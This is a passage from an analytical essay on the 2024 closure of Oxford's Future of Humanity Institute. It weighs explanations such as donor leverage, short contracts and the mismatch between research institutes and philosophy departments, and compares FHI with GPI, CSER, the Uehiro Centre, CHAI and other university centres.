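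Someone whom reviewers consulted about FHI's place in Oxford and its options has written that the consultation took place before the controversy over Bostrom, and that relations were already very bad by then. This is further evidence that the trouble came first, and it gives some support to the former employee's claim that a formal review took place in early 2022.

Concern for its reputation could still have influenced Oxford's decision to close the institute. Bostrom says that Oxford told him the email had nothing to do with it, but having just cleared him of racism, the university would have been prudent to say so whether or not it was true. The finding in his favour is better evidence that the email was not the reason, because it removed the obvious official ground for acting on the email.

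The scandals may have mattered most by making a rescue harder. A college or another faculty that took FHI in would have gained a famous group with a rich donor, but after the scandals it would also have taken on a director under investigation and a connection with a notorious fraud. Nobody has dated the talks with the Faculty of Physics, so it's impossible to say whether the scandals affected them. They are best seen as one more reason not to save an institute that the Faculty of Philosophy had already stopped supporting.

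FHI's reputation among philosophers is a separate possible reason, and it fits the dates. The Faculty could have thought for years that FHI's work lacked substance and become less willing to host it as it grew. The remark by the academic from another department suggests this. It would be a legitimate reason under the principle of academic self-government, but the Faculty would need to defend it with an assessment of the work, and none is public.

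### What donors can do when a university doesn't use their money

Donors also have a principled case. A university that accepts money for a purpose has promised to use it for that purpose, and control over appointments doesn't entitle it to break that promise or put it off indefinitely. If universities could ignore the restrictions on gifts they accept, donors would stop giving or give elsewhere.

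American donors complain that courts seldom help them. Moody (2026), in *Report Finds Little Recourse for Donors*, describes the Philanthropy Roundtable's review of ten years of court rulings. The Roundtable, a non-profit that speaks for donors and wants new legislation, concluded that recipients can usually disregard the purpose of a restricted gift and leave donors with "no legal recourse". In many states, only the attorney general can sue to enforce a charitable gift, so judges dismiss donors' cases without deciding who was right.

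In one of the group's examples, the son of a man who had given Ohio State University $30 million questioned how the university was using the money, but he could not get the case heard because the estate had no legal standing. In another, a donor gave Dartmouth College $1.8 million to maintain its golf course. Dartmouth later closed the course and spent the remaining money on other things, and the donor's estate could not recover it.

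The group had already taken a side when it chose its cases, and a review of lawsuits leaves out all the gifts that caused no dispute. Some of the cases are about whether a university may rename a chapel or a law school, which has little to do with unspent research money. But Doug White, a philanthropy adviser, told Moody that he generally agreed with the findings, though he warned that whether a university has kept to an agreement is often a matter of interpretation.

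These rulings don't apply in Oxford. In England the Attorney General also acts to protect charitable gifts, but the Charities Act 2011 lets "any person interested in the charity" bring a case as well. Courts don't count every donor as an interested person, so whether a donor could sue would depend on the facts. A grant made by contract is simpler, because the funder can sue for breach. Even then, Open Philanthropy would have had to show that Oxford had promised to fill the posts by a certain date, and a careful university would avoid making that promise.

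A foundation that still makes grants can put more pressure on a university by withholding money than by suing. The estates in the American examples had already handed over all the money, so they had nothing left to withhold. Open Philanthropy had kept back the part of its award that depended on hiring, and Oxford could hope for more grants from it in other fields. The 2018 Koch agreement gave the funder even more leverage, with yearly payments and a requirement that the university return whatever it didn't spend.

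Such terms protect the donor's money but not the work it was meant to fund. When a university stops hiring, the foundation can keep or recover its money and give it to someone else, but the institute still loses its staff. Withholding the money would also have put little pressure on a faculty that didn't want FHI to grow.

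## The view that such institutes and academic departments are badly matched

Unlike the explanations so far, a structural one doesn't depend on blaming slow administrators, a stubborn director or a faculty that would not spend a donor's money. On this view, FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy judged work differently, employed different kinds of people and planned over different periods, so they would probably have clashed even with a tactful director and efficient administrators. Ough leans towards this view and calls the pairing "increasingly unwieldy".

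### Papers and ideas

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other academics cite often, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

In its early years FHI had to produce the kind of work the Faculty valued, because money was short and grants came with promised outputs. Sandberg recalls that members felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise. Later donors attached fewer obligations, and Bostrom asked less and less for conventional publications. The mismatch therefore grew as FHI became more successful. FHI's website shows a similar shift, from a stated mission in 2008 to "bring excellent scholarship to bear" on big questions to one in 2017 to explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future".

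At FHI's 2019 brainstorming session about what might destroy the institute, someone suggested that too much of its research stayed in private online documents and never reached anyone else. Ten colleagues voted for this suggestion, and no suggestion got more than fifteen votes. Philosophers in the Faculty could hardly admire research that FHI had not shown to anyone.

People still disagree about how philosophers should judge FHI's output. In the online discussion of Sandberg's report, Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI researcher, credited the institute with fourteen ideas or lines of argument, including the study of "information hazards", which are pieces of true information that could do harm if they spread. Another participant, replying to similar praise, said that FHI seemed to have produced very few important papers in nearly two decades from the viewpoint of a generic philosophy faculty.

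Bowerman's contrast is a little too simple, though. British universities receive part of their public research money based on a periodic national assessment. In 2021, publications counted for 60% of a subject's result and effects outside academia for 25%. FHI's researchers had advised parliament and the United Nations, which is the kind of work departments like to cite in their submissions. The Faculty therefore had some reason to value FHI's influence outside academia, even if most philosophers didn't care for it.

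### An institute of non-philosophers

FHI was in the Faculty of Philosophy largely because Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow there when he asked for James Martin's money. Its research soon extended well beyond philosophy. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and at his interview in 2005 he had to explain some of it to the Faculty's assessors. As far as Sandberg knows, FHI's project with the insurer Amlin was Oxford philosophy's first collaboration with industry. By the end, FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

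According to the sociologist Andrew Abbott, departments find this difficult because those in the same subject form a labour market, in which each trains new academics and hires people the others have trained. A philosophy faculty can therefore judge a young philosopher quite easily and can expect other faculties to hire its own students. No similar market existed for people who worked on pandemics one year and AI the next. Many of FHI's hires later went to AI companies, think tanks and non-profits, where their success did little for the Faculty's standing among other philosophy departments.

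Ough also writes that FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it. He gives no figures, and the claim depends on who is counted. Oxford has many more philosophers than the roughly 40 staff FHI had at its peak, but many of them work mainly for their colleges, so FHI may have outnumbered the people the Faculty itself employed. This second comparison is more relevant to the workload, because the Faculty's office had to administer FHI's staff, while the colleges had their own offices.

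### Planning by grant and planning by retirement

Departments change subjects more slowly than FHI did, which is the serious point in Bostrom's caricature of the Faculty, in which a post in ancient philosophy becomes vacant every forty years. FHI tried to find neglected subjects, show that progress was possible and then leave them to others. It worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its first years and had largely dropped the subject by the early 2010s, when AI became more important. A department that has appointed a permanent specialist in enhancement can't drop the subject in this way, and it also has students to teach every year.

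Because its contracts are short, an institute has to hire far more often than a department of the same size. Suppose an institute has 40 staff on three-year contracts and extends 30% of the contracts once, for another three years. The average stay is 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 years, so the institute must hire about ten people a year to stay the same size. A department of 40 whose members stay for thirty years needs to hire only one or two.

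| | Institute on short contracts | Department with permanent posts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 40 |
| Average stay | 3.9 years | 30 years |
| Appointments needed each year | About 10 | 1 or 2 |

The department's figures are invented, but the 30% is Sandberg's estimate for FHI, and two-year contracts would widen the gap. Just to stay the same size, an institute of this kind creates about eight times as much recruitment work as a department of equal size. It needs more business cases, adverts and panels, even if everybody fills in the forms perfectly. This makes it easier to believe that the Faculty's capacity for hiring was limited, an explanation that doesn't require anyone there to have disliked FHI.

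### How fixed-term contracts helped and harmed FHI

FHI might have reduced this work by offering longer contracts, but short ones suited its habit of taking risks on unproven people. Sandberg adds that short contracts attracted people who loved the work and put off "careerists".

Chappell, who had objected that short contracts deter mid-career academics, replied that not wanting to gamble with one's career doesn't make someone a careerist. Another participant worried about the mental health of researchers who have to wonder every couple of years whether they need a new career. This participant thought that if short contracts were meant to avoid Oxford's dismissal procedures, a better lesson for future institutes might be to set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security.

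Both objections are persuasive for senior staff but weaker for junior ones, who face short contracts almost everywhere in academia. FHI also kept some of its older researchers for a long time, and Sandberg, Ord and Drexler all stayed until it closed. Sandberg's eighteen years would have taken six three-year contracts, though nobody has published his actual terms.

The contracts also gave the Faculty an easy way to end FHI. Permanent academic staff at Oxford are unusually hard to remove. Most British universities can make academics redundant fairly freely under a 1988 law, but as The 21 Group's *Today it may be UIS, tomorrow you …* (2026) explains, Oxford and Cambridge give their wider academic communities a formal role in authorising redundancies. (The group campaigns against university managements, so it has an interest in praising this safeguard, but the difference is real.) If FHI's researchers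 had held permanent posts, the Faculty would probably have had to give its reasons for closing the institute and defend them openly in front of academics from other subjects.

Instead it announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Under British law, the end of a fixed-term contract counts as a dismissal, and someone who has worked on a series of them for four years normally becomes permanent unless the employer can justify keeping them on fixed terms. Universities often justify this by saying that outside funding is temporary. How Oxford applied these rules to FHI's long-serving staff isn't public.

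To part quietly with 70% of its recruits, FHI needed contracts under which people left unless somebody acted to keep them. These contracts let FHI choose its staff while it could hire, but once the Faculty controlled hiring, FHI lost staff if the Faculty did nothing. FHI could not easily have had the first effect without the second.

### Research on university centres

Scholars of higher education have studied such units for decades, mostly in the United States, where they are called centres, institutes or "organized research units", a term that came into use at the University of California after the Second World War. By 2011 a directory listed more than 15,000 research centres in the country, most of them at research universities. Freeman's *Research Centers and Institutes* randomly sampled 20 public research universities in 2004 and found between 8 and 153 centres at each, with a median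 of 51.

Centres spread because they do things that departments do badly. *Beyond Academic Departments*, an early study of their origins and control, found that institutes let universities accept new responsibilities, usually with a narrower set of functions than a department has. The historian Roger Geiger went further in 1990, arguing that centres had been the decisive factor in the growth of American university research after the war. Gerald Stahler and William Tash then surveyed the universities whose research grew fastest in the 1980s and concluded that centres helped bring in large increases in funding by concentrating resources on particular areas. A later grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research awards, summarises both arguments.

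Stahler and Tash surveyed only universities that grew quickly, so we can't tell from their survey whether those that grew slowly had just as many centres. The grant was for a broader survey of at least 75 of the 150 largest research universities, but that survey concentrated on centres that worked with industry. These centres differ importantly from FHI because an engineering department usually understands what an industrial partner wants.

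The friction in this research resembles FHI's more closely. In 2003, Bozeman and Boardman described a newer type of centre, with many purposes and disciplines, as organised almost entirely around problems, with little regard for established subjects. They think this gives such centres great potential, but it also means no single department is their natural home. Emmert had written in *Bridging the Gap* in 1990 that centres cause conflict on campus and leave their research staff in organisational limbo. He generally favoured centres and considered their troubles a reason to manage them better.

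*University Research Centers*, published by the American Association of Geographers, warns that a department may not get proper recognition for what its members achieve through a centre, and that centres can become as rigid as the departments they were meant to get around. A university with money and people tied up in old centres has less left for new subjects. FHI would have had some sympathy with this, as Sandberg himself thinks it is good for organisations to close before they lose their purpose.

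Jeremy Knowles, who had just stepped down as dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, listed five related concerns about centres in Harvard Magazine's *Getting Centered*: "function, funding, space, accountability, and lifetime". Oxford could have raised all five with FHI, particularly lifetime, because the institute began as a three-year project and nobody ever agreed when or how it should end.

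This research makes the structural view more plausible but also limits what it can explain. If a typical large American university has around fifty centres, most of them must get along with their hosts tolerably well, or universities would have stopped creating them. Nobody seems to have counted how often a host closes a centre that still has money. Much of the evidence also comes from people who run centres. A 2004 survey of the directors of 604 centres, published by the AAMC, the association of American medical schools, found great variety in what the centres did. Directors are a good source on that, but a department head might have described the same centres quite differently.

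### Henry Manne's centre

Two American cases test the view more directly. Henry Manne was a law professor who wanted lawyers and judges to learn economics. In 1974 he founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami, with money from companies and conservative foundations. It became best known for short courses, first for law professors and then for federal judges. By 1990 about two-fifths of all federal judges had attended one. That was far more influence than FHI had, but courses for judges produce few law-review articles and teach few of a law school's own students.

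Manne moved the centre to Emory University in Atlanta in 1980. After relations at Emory went wrong, he moved it in 1986 to George Mason University, where it remains. He also became dean of George Mason's law school and rebuilt its faculty around law and economics. The centre no longer had to persuade its host that the subject mattered, because the host had largely adopted the centre's standards.

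This is fairly good evidence that the arrangement matters. Manne's personality and many of his donors moved with him, so neither can fully explain why the centre lasted at George Mason when it hadn't elsewhere. But as dean he also had far more power there, and a difficult director may cause less trouble in that position. The solution also had drawbacks for everyone else. Law professors who had joined a general law school ended up in one devoted to a single approach, and George Mason later became the best-known American example of donor influence on appointments.

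FHI could not have copied this, because Oxford would never have rebuilt its philosophy faculty around existential risk, and there would have been good reasons to object if it had tried. But the case suggests that moving to another host is worthwhile only if the new host wants the same kind of work. FHI's proposed transfer to the Faculty of Physics would not have met that condition, at least for the philosophers.

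### Harvard's Technology and Social Change project

The closest parallel to FHI's closure is a dispute at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government. The sociologist Joan Donovan ran its Technology and Social Change project, which studied how people spread false information online. Donovan was well known and had raised millions of dollars from foundations. In early 2023 the student newspaper reported that the school would end the project by the summer of 2024. Donovan left for Boston University in August 2023.

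The school said it ended the project because of a long-standing rule that a faculty member must lead every research project. Donovan was a staff member. The school said it had looked for a professor with the time and interest to take over, found none, and then given the project more than a year to wind down. It denied firing Donovan and said most of the team had stayed on in other jobs.

Donovan considered the rule a pretext. In December 2023, with help from a legal charity for whistleblowers, Donovan asked the federal education department and the Massachusetts attorney general to investigate, alleging that Harvard had shut the project down to protect its relationship with people connected to Facebook. Donovan had obtained internal Facebook documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen's leak and planned to publish an archive of them. In October 2021 a former Facebook executive challenged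 Donovan's remarks about the documents at a meeting of the school's donors and advisers, and soon afterwards the dean began asking critical questions about the project. In December 2021 the charity of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan announced a $500 million gift to Harvard for an institute on natural and artificial intelligence. Donovan also said the school had restricted the project's hiring, spending and fundraising.

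Harvard denied that Facebook had influenced its decisions, and the couple's charity said it had played no part in Donovan's departure. The order of events makes the suspicion understandable, but a gift of that size takes a long time to arrange, and it went to a different part of the university. Another group at the Kennedy School published an archive of the Facebook documents in 2023, which the school would have been unlikely to allow if it was trying to please the company. But the school had let Donovan lead the project for years before it applied its rule, and it hasn't explained very well why the rule became urgent when it did.

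Even if Harvard's account is entirely true, the project and the school were badly matched. A researcher without a professorship had built a large team on soft money inside a school that allowed only professors to lead research. This exception mattered more as the team grew, and no professor had a strong reason to take responsibility for someone else's project. If Donovan is right, the arrangement still helps explain what happened, because it gave the school a respectable way to close a project it wanted to close for other reasons.

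The rule would not have affected FHI, since Bostrom was a professor, and nobody has alleged that a rival donor wanted FHI closed. The two cases are alike mainly in that a host that had once welcomed the group restricted its growth while funders were still interested, then let it run down over years without finding that its research was bad.

### Closure without money and closure with it

Most institutes that rely on temporary funding close simply because the funding runs out. UK in a Changing Europe, a research centre on Britain's relations with the European Union, has been at King's College London since 2014 and will close at the end of 2026. Its main funder was the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public body that awarded money for a few years at a time. In 2019, for example, the ESRC announced £3.19 million for another three years.

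In September 2024 the centre's director, Anand Menon, announced that the ESRC would not renew the grant after April 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *King’s thinktank focused on UK-Europe ties loses public funding*. The head of the ESRC defended the decision in Times Higher Education's *ESRC chief defends ending funding for Brexit thinktank* (2024), saying that a funder that never ended old projects could not start new ones. In an open letter, 38 MPs and 28 peers asked the ESRC to reconsider because they feared that closing such a successful centre would make work with public impact look like a low priority, according to Times Higher Education's *MPs urge ESRC to rethink defunding King’s Brexit thinktank* (2024). The centre stayed open for more than a year and a half after the grant was due to end, before Menon decided it was ["time to bring down the curtain"], in a statement quoted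 in Times Higher Education's *King’s Brexit thinktank to close after losing funding* (2026).

This case suggests that different measures of success don't always lead to conflict. Menon's centre also aimed at influence outside academia. He had appeared on the BBC's main political debate programme more than any other academic in the previous decade, which would do little to get a paper into a political science journal. Yet there is no sign that King's resented the centre. King's College London's *UK in a Changing Europe to close after 12 years* (2026) praises it for making social science accessible to a wider public. It probably helped that King's also valued this kind of work, which people at its Policy Institute regard as a normal part of the job.

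At Cambridge, a loss of funding coincided with a quarrel between scientists and the university. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds medical science for the government, ended its core support for research that included three well-known neuroscience programmes, whose leaders are now leaving the university. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* (2026) reports that leading scientists whom Cambridge is making redundant accuse it of handling the process badly. Such cuts also affect other staff. The 21 Group's *Cambridge University and the MRC Units* (2026) stresses how much the MRC's units at Cambridge relied on experienced technical, administrative and professional staff, who tend to get less attention in the press.

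Cambridge had not asked the MRC to withdraw, but as the employer it had to decide who would lose their job. Any university that hosts a large, externally funded group takes this risk, and the Faculty of Philosophy would have had much less money of its own than a medical school to deal with it.

| Group | What happened to its money | What its host did |
|---|---|---|
| UK in a Changing Europe | The ESRC declined to renew its grant | Praised the centre and announced the closure |
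| Cambridge neuroscience programmes | The MRC ended core support | Made staff redundant, and faces complaints about the process |
| Technology and Social Change project | Foundations had given millions of dollars | Ended the project, citing its rule on faculty leadership |
| FHI | Part of its largest award was unspent | Stopped hiring, then let contracts lapse |

FHI still had its funder when the freeze began. One anonymous participant in the discussion of Sandberg's report estimated that FHI had at least £10 million in 2020. The participant seems to have inferred this from the size of the 2018 award, and the estimate may well be too high because part of that award depended on hiring. £10 million would have covered ten years of spending at FHI's 2017 level, and even a third of that would have covered about three years.

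The structural view therefore explains why FHI was difficult to host, and why it became more so after 2018, when it had more staff and fewer obligations to publish. It explains the freeze less well. For fifteen years FHI had been a group of mostly unconventional researchers on short contracts, and the Faculty knew this when it accepted the largest gift in its history. The Faculty also let GPI, a more conventional institute, go on hiring. Somebody still had to decide that the mismatch with FHI had become intolerable, and the Faculty could instead have asked for more papers, a smaller institute or a different host.

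## How other risk institutes fared with their hosts

If a poor match with a philosophy faculty was enough to ruin FHI, similar institutes should have had similar trouble. GPI is the closest comparison because it shared FHI's host, building and some of its donors. Institutes at Cambridge and Berkeley differ from FHI in more ways, but they help test particular explanations.

### A second institute in the same faculty

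GPI opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Global Priorities Institute*. Oxford's Development Office announced the opening that April. FHI's staff say their relations with the Faculty worsened in the same year. The Faculty took in another institute with the same main donor just as this trouble was starting, so it can't have objected very strongly to effective altruist money at that point.

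GPI's first research focus was longtermism, which also underlies much of FHI's work. Ough describes GPI as "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible".

The Global Priorities Institute's founding director, Hilary Greaves, was already an Oxford philosopher. Eva Vivalt, an economist, took over in 2023 while on leave from the University of Toronto. She wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she would return to Toronto that autumn to meet her teaching obligations. Bostrom was also a professor, but he had spent most of his career running an institute that required no teaching, while Greaves and Vivalt had worked in ordinary departments.

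In a January 2022 update, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) called research its "bread-and-butter product" and named publication in prestigious journals as one of its goals. Over the previous year its researchers had written seven new working papers, submitted seven to top journals and had two accepted. That isn't many for 15 full-time researchers, even allowing for slow journals and recent arrivals. FHI had published far more in its first years with a much smaller staff. If the Faculty preferred GPI's work, the reason must have been where it was published. GPI's final publication list includes articles by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which almost any philosophy department would be glad to have.

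GPI feared that its research might become too "ivory-tower", the opposite of what FHI's critics feared about FHI. It planned closer contact with people who make practical decisions about giving.

GPI also took part in the academic job market, which FHI mostly did not, and had results that a philosophy faculty can easily recognise as success. Its three online workshops in 2020–21 attracted 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside the institute. Its training programme for pre-doctoral economists placed 14 alumni at universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. One of its postdoctoral researchers, the philosopher David Thorstad, left to become an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University.

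Some of GPI's work went against its donors' priorities. Thorstad published papers challenging the astronomical value that longtermists attach to reducing existential risk, and the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, two economists connected with GPI, argued that reducing the risk of extinction isn't uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. The donors may still have had influence, since they chose to fund an institute devoted to these questions, but there was little at GPI to support a faculty's worry that Open Philanthropy was buying conclusions.

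### Who hired GPI's researchers

GPI recruited in the autumn of 2020 and issued three contracts to philosophers, who started in August 2021, October 2021 and January 2022. A former FHI employee also had an offer from late 2020 and started in October 2021. GPI's contracts therefore do not prove that the Faculty let GPI hire while FHI could not, because the Faculty may only have been honouring decisions made before the freeze.

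GPI's later appointments are better evidence. Vivalt became its director more than two years after the freeze began. In an online discussion of the research agendas that GPI published in November 2024, Vivalt wrote that the institute had also hired a few people in psychology and AI. FHI wanted to hire in AI too, and a donor would have paid for it.

Vivalt's appointment also weakens Sandberg's complaint that senior people from other disciplines were nearly impossible to appoint, since Vivalt was an economist who came to run an institute in the Faculty of Philosophy. But Vivalt had a job in Toronto to return to, so Oxford took on little long-term risk. FHI might have brought in senior biologists or computer scientists the same way, if their employers had been willing to give them leave.

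Some people doubt that the Faculty hired GPI's staff. One participant in an earlier online discussion claimed that GPI could keep recruiting only because an outside body, the Forethought Foundation, helped it bypass the department. The former FHI employee replied that, as far as they knew, most or all of GPI's staff worked for the university.

The claim had some basis. William MacAskill, a philosopher at GPI and a co-founder of effective altruism, set up the Forethought Foundation in 2018. According to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, the foundation was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and worked closely with GPI until the foundation shut down in 2024. Its offices were also in Trajan House, so a visitor could easily have confused it with GPI.

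But the evidence on employment favours the former employee. *David Thorstad CV* lists GPI under employment from 2020 to 2023 and gives an address in the Faculty of Philosophy. Thorstad's fellowship at an Oxford college during those years was unpaid, and GPI could not legally employ anyone, so the employer was almost certainly the university. One CV doesn't show who employed the rest of the staff, and the Forethought Foundation may have paid some people who worked alongside them.

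Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for GPI's operational costs, to be paid via Oxford and the Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity formerly known as the Centre for Effective Altruism. The foundation doesn't say how much went by each route. Paying some of the money through the charity may have spared the Faculty some paperwork, but FHI also had some of its operating costs paid through a charity, so this probably wasn't the decisive difference between the two institutes.

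Size is a more serious rival explanation. GPI took four years to reach 15 researchers, and in 2020–21 it filled only a few posts. At its peak, FHI needed far more appointments than that just to keep its staff numbers steady. A faculty with a small office could reasonably have decided that it had the capacity to handle GPI's recruitment but not FHI's.

This explanation works for 2020 but is less convincing later. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size, when its budget would have covered perhaps 12 to 15 people, roughly as many as GPI had. The Faculty still treated the two differently, so by then it must have been responding to something besides the number of contracts, such as FHI's record, its director or its plans to grow again.

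### GPI's closure

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. Ough's book, published that summer, still described GPI as the institute that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy.

In its closing statement, the Global Priorities Institute celebrated seven years of papers, lectures and workshops but gave no reason for the closure. It said interested researchers would continue to work on many of the questions. No explanation from the university, the funders or former staff has been found either.

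Vivalt's comments on the research agendas of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) didn't mention any plan to close it. Vivalt was resigning for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales would be acting director. Money was less freely available than it had been, which Vivalt said called for some different decisions at the margin. But Vivalt also called an outsider's account of GPI's finances misleading, partly because Open Philanthropy was not its only funder. GPI had cut back a fellowship programme for doctoral students because running it took so much of its researchers' time, not because of money.

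There is no public evidence that the Faculty brought about GPI's end, or that GPI ran out of money. The cause affects how much the comparison with FHI can show. If the Faculty closed GPI while donors were still willing to fund it, GPI's conventional papers and academic leadership only delayed its closure a little. The available evidence shows how the Faculty treated GPI while FHI was under restriction, but not its attitude afterwards.

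### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER in Cambridge has lasted longer than GPI and covers subjects closer to FHI's. Its founders gave it a better start inside the university than FHI had. Price held a senior chair in philosophy at Cambridge and Rees was one of Britain's best-known scientists, whereas Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow when he proposed FHI. The third founder, Tallinn, brought money and connections from the technology industry.

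CSER now belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with two centres that study AI. Unlike a philosophy faculty, the institute consists of interdisciplinary centres, so its staff are used to people whose work doesn't fit one subject. CSER needs such a host because its researchers are about as varied as FHI's were. In 2022 they published 24 pieces of work, including papers on extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions, in journals such as *Nature*. The Oxford philosophers would probably have struggled to judge a paper on volcanoes, however good it was.

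CSER is therefore evidence against the idea that universities can't accommodate interdisciplinary research on catastrophe. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had repaired FHI's relations with its head of administration, later became CSER's executive director. CSER's host and its manager probably both helped, so the case fits both the structural view and the management view.

Cambridge still raises money for its existential risk centre, whereas FHI's host had forbidden FHI to raise money at all. Cambridge's fundraising appeal, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, invites donations by card or direct debit and refers larger donors to the head of development for arts and humanities.

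No dispute like FHI's has become public at Cambridge. Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, complained with Cremer about pressure not to offend funders, but their complaint was about donors and colleagues in the field, not the university. The lack of public complaints is only weak evidence that relations are good. FHI had been unable to hire normally for well over a year before many people in effective altruism found out, and staff seldom publish grievances against a host while they hope it will give them another contract.

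### Whether teaching has made CSER secure

Centres on soft money are often advised to start teaching. Students bring fees, and a university that has admitted them must find somebody to teach them. A course also gives a centre work that other academics understand. CSER has followed this advice with a master's degree in global risk and resilience, and one of its staff holds an assistant professorship in the same subject, a university teaching post at Cambridge.

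The change is limited, though. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, an undated staff list from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, includes 18 people. Only one is an assistant professor. Eight are research associates or senior research associates, whose jobs at Cambridge usually depend on grants. The rest include managers, visitors and affiliates.

A $1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute let CSER fund a full five-year position for its next director, according to the institute's record of the grant, *University of Cambridge* (2023). The historian Matthew Connelly was to start in July 2023. According to the record, CSER could not have recruited a director, or at least one of this calibre, without the money. If the whole grant went to the post, it would provide $200,000 a year.

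When CSER was more than ten years old, Cambridge still did not pay its director out of core funds. The five years of donor funding for the post run out in the summer of 2028. Unless the university takes over the salary or another donor appears, CSER will then have no money for its director, the same problem any institute faces when a three-year grant ends. Cambridge's treatment of its neuroscientists after the Medical Research Council withdrew shows that a distinguished record doesn't guarantee that the university will step in.

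The gift also raises the worry that donors influence appointments, particularly as Tallinn co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and CSER. There is no sign that the donor chose Connelly. Cambridge evidently trusts its selection process enough to take money for a named post from a friendly organisation. Oxford could have accepted a similar gift for a co-director of FHI if it had wanted one.

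Teaching also can't explain how CSER survived its first decade, although it may help in the next. The Future of Life Institute described CSER's activities in 2022, by which time it had lasted a decade, as publishing papers, running conferences, advising governments and talking to the press. It did not mention a degree. Universities may give teaching posts to centres they have already decided to keep, so the posts may result from a centre's security more than they contribute to it.

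Teaching also takes time. Bostrom wanted to protect his researchers from it, and they used the freedom to produce a good deal of unusual work. A director who wants researchers to spend all their time on neglected problems will see running a master's degree as a large sacrifice for a safer position. After what happened at Oxford, it seems worth having at least some of the staff teach.

### The Uehiro Centre and Berkeley

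The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics is another donor-funded centre in the Faculty of Philosophy, which also housed FHI. Savulescu led it from its founding in the early 2000s and held a chair in practical ethics funded by the Uehiro Foundation, a Japanese charity. The philosopher Roger Crisp took over after Savulescu moved to Singapore. The university employs the staff, as it did at FHI, and the foundation has remained the main donor. In 2024, the year FHI closed, the centre became the Uehiro Oxford Institute.

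The Faculty has been able to live with the donor-funded Uehiro Centre for more than twenty years, even though its founder wrote enthusiastically about human enhancement, a subject at least as controversial as existential risk. But practical ethics is a recognised branch of philosophy, and a chair is a far more stable foundation than a series of short contracts. The Centre has also changed directors, which FHI never did.

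Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) studies how to make AI systems reliably beneficial to people. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded it in 2016. Berkeley employs the staff, and Open Philanthropy has been the main funder, giving about $5.6 million at the start and about $11.4 million more in 2021.

CHAI had the same main donor as FHI and a strong interest in the same danger. But its director was a leading figure in his host department's discipline, so the department could judge his students and papers without help. This supports the structural view, although computer science departments also get a lot of outside money and are used to large research groups that come and go with grants. The Faculty of Philosophy had hardly any such experience before FHI.

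### What Oxford kept and started

Oxford's other work on AI helps show whether it objected to FHI's subject. In March 2025, eleven months after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a new programme in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025). The programme supports postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics who do technical work that can help governments and others govern AI.

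This comes to about £1.06 million a year, roughly FHI's whole budget in 2017. Within a year of closing FHI, Oxford was taking money from FHI's main donor for work that FHI used to do. An observer online noted that a handful of people from FHI had joined the Initiative. The host this time was the Oxford Martin School, FHI's first supporter.

Other parts of Oxford also accept Open Philanthropy's money. The foundation recommended a gift of $264,666 to the Blavatnik School of Government for a project on protecting advanced AI systems from theft. It also lists two grants to Oxford for malaria vaccines, worth about $9 million together. These grants are hard to reconcile with a general dislike at Oxford of the foundation or of research into the dangers of AI.

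The other risk institutes are weaker evidence about Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, because their money goes to other units. But the Faculty has its own AI work at the Institute for Ethics in AI, which began with a £150 million gift to Oxford from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. The gift was announced in 2019, and most of it was for a new humanities building. The philosopher John Tasioulas was the institute's first director. The Faculty was therefore preparing to host a well-funded institute on AI shortly before the freeze at FHI.

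One participant in the online discussion of the freeze guessed that Oxford was reconsidering FHI because of its new Institute for Ethics in AI. The dates fit, and the Faculty might have felt less need for FHI once it had its own institute for AI ethics, but the two did quite different work. An admirer of FHI wrote after the closure that GPI was the closest thing to it at Oxford, and that no idea from the Institute for Ethics in AI had affected their thinking. This is a partisan judgement, but it suggests why the Faculty might not have seen FHI and the new institute as duplicates either.

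Soon after FHI closed, Oxford announced the Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty, with the promise of "big-picture thinking about a future of AI that enhances human flourishing". FHI could have described itself in nearly the same words, so the philosophers probably did not think large questions about AI were beneath them. They may still have disliked FHI's approach, including its rough estimates, interest in extinction and preference for unpublished documents over journal articles.

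### Five institutes compared

| Institute | Host unit | Leadership | Main money | Teaching role | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Bostrom throughout | Oxford Martin School, later Open Philanthropy | Doctoral scholarships | Closed in April 2024 |
| GPI | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Greaves, then Vivalt, then Bales as acting director | Open Philanthropy and private donors | Doctoral scholarships and training for economists | Closed in July 2025, reason not public |
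| CSER | Institute for Technology and Humanity, Cambridge | Connelly, appointed in 2023 | Grants and gifts, including one for the director's post | Master's degree | Open |
| Uehiro Centre | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Savulescu, then Crisp | Uehiro Foundation | Master's degree in practical ethics | Open under a new name |
| CHAI | Computer science, Berkeley | Russell | Open Philanthropy | Supervises doctoral students | Open |

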